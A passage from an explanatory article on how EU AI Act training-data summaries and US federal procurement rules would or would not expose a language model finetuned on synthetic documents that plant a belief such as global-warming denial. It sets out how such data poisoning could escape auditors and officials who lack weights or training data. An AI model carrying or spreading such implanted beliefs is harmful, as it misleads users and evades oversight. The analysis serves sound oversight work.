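The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they used synthetic data. xAI's summary for Grok is one example.

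An auditor could learn from such a summary that a developer trained on machine-written text, but not that the text denied global warming. Most developers now use synthetic data, so its presence is hardly suspicious. The Act also requires most developers to keep more detailed technical documentation, including how they selected and filtered their data. The Commission can request this documentation and in some cases demand access to the model. Schools, journalists and independent researchers have no such right.

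A company that finetunes someone else's model may have to disclose even less. Under the Commission's guidelines, it normally takes on a model developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Training Olmo 3 on one set of synthetic documents would use far less than that.

US federal rules address ideology directly only for models that the government buys. An executive order of July 2025 directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first requires a model to be truthful and to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. The second requires ideological neutrality, and the order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of what the government does not want. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily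 find out about them.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to obtain basic documentation about each model. Agencies can also ask about training, tests for bias, and changes made by resellers. But under the order, sellers can show neutrality by disclosing material such as system prompts, specifications and test results, and officials should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A seller could therefore supply all the usual documents without giving the agency what it needs to run a probe, compare activations or search the training data.
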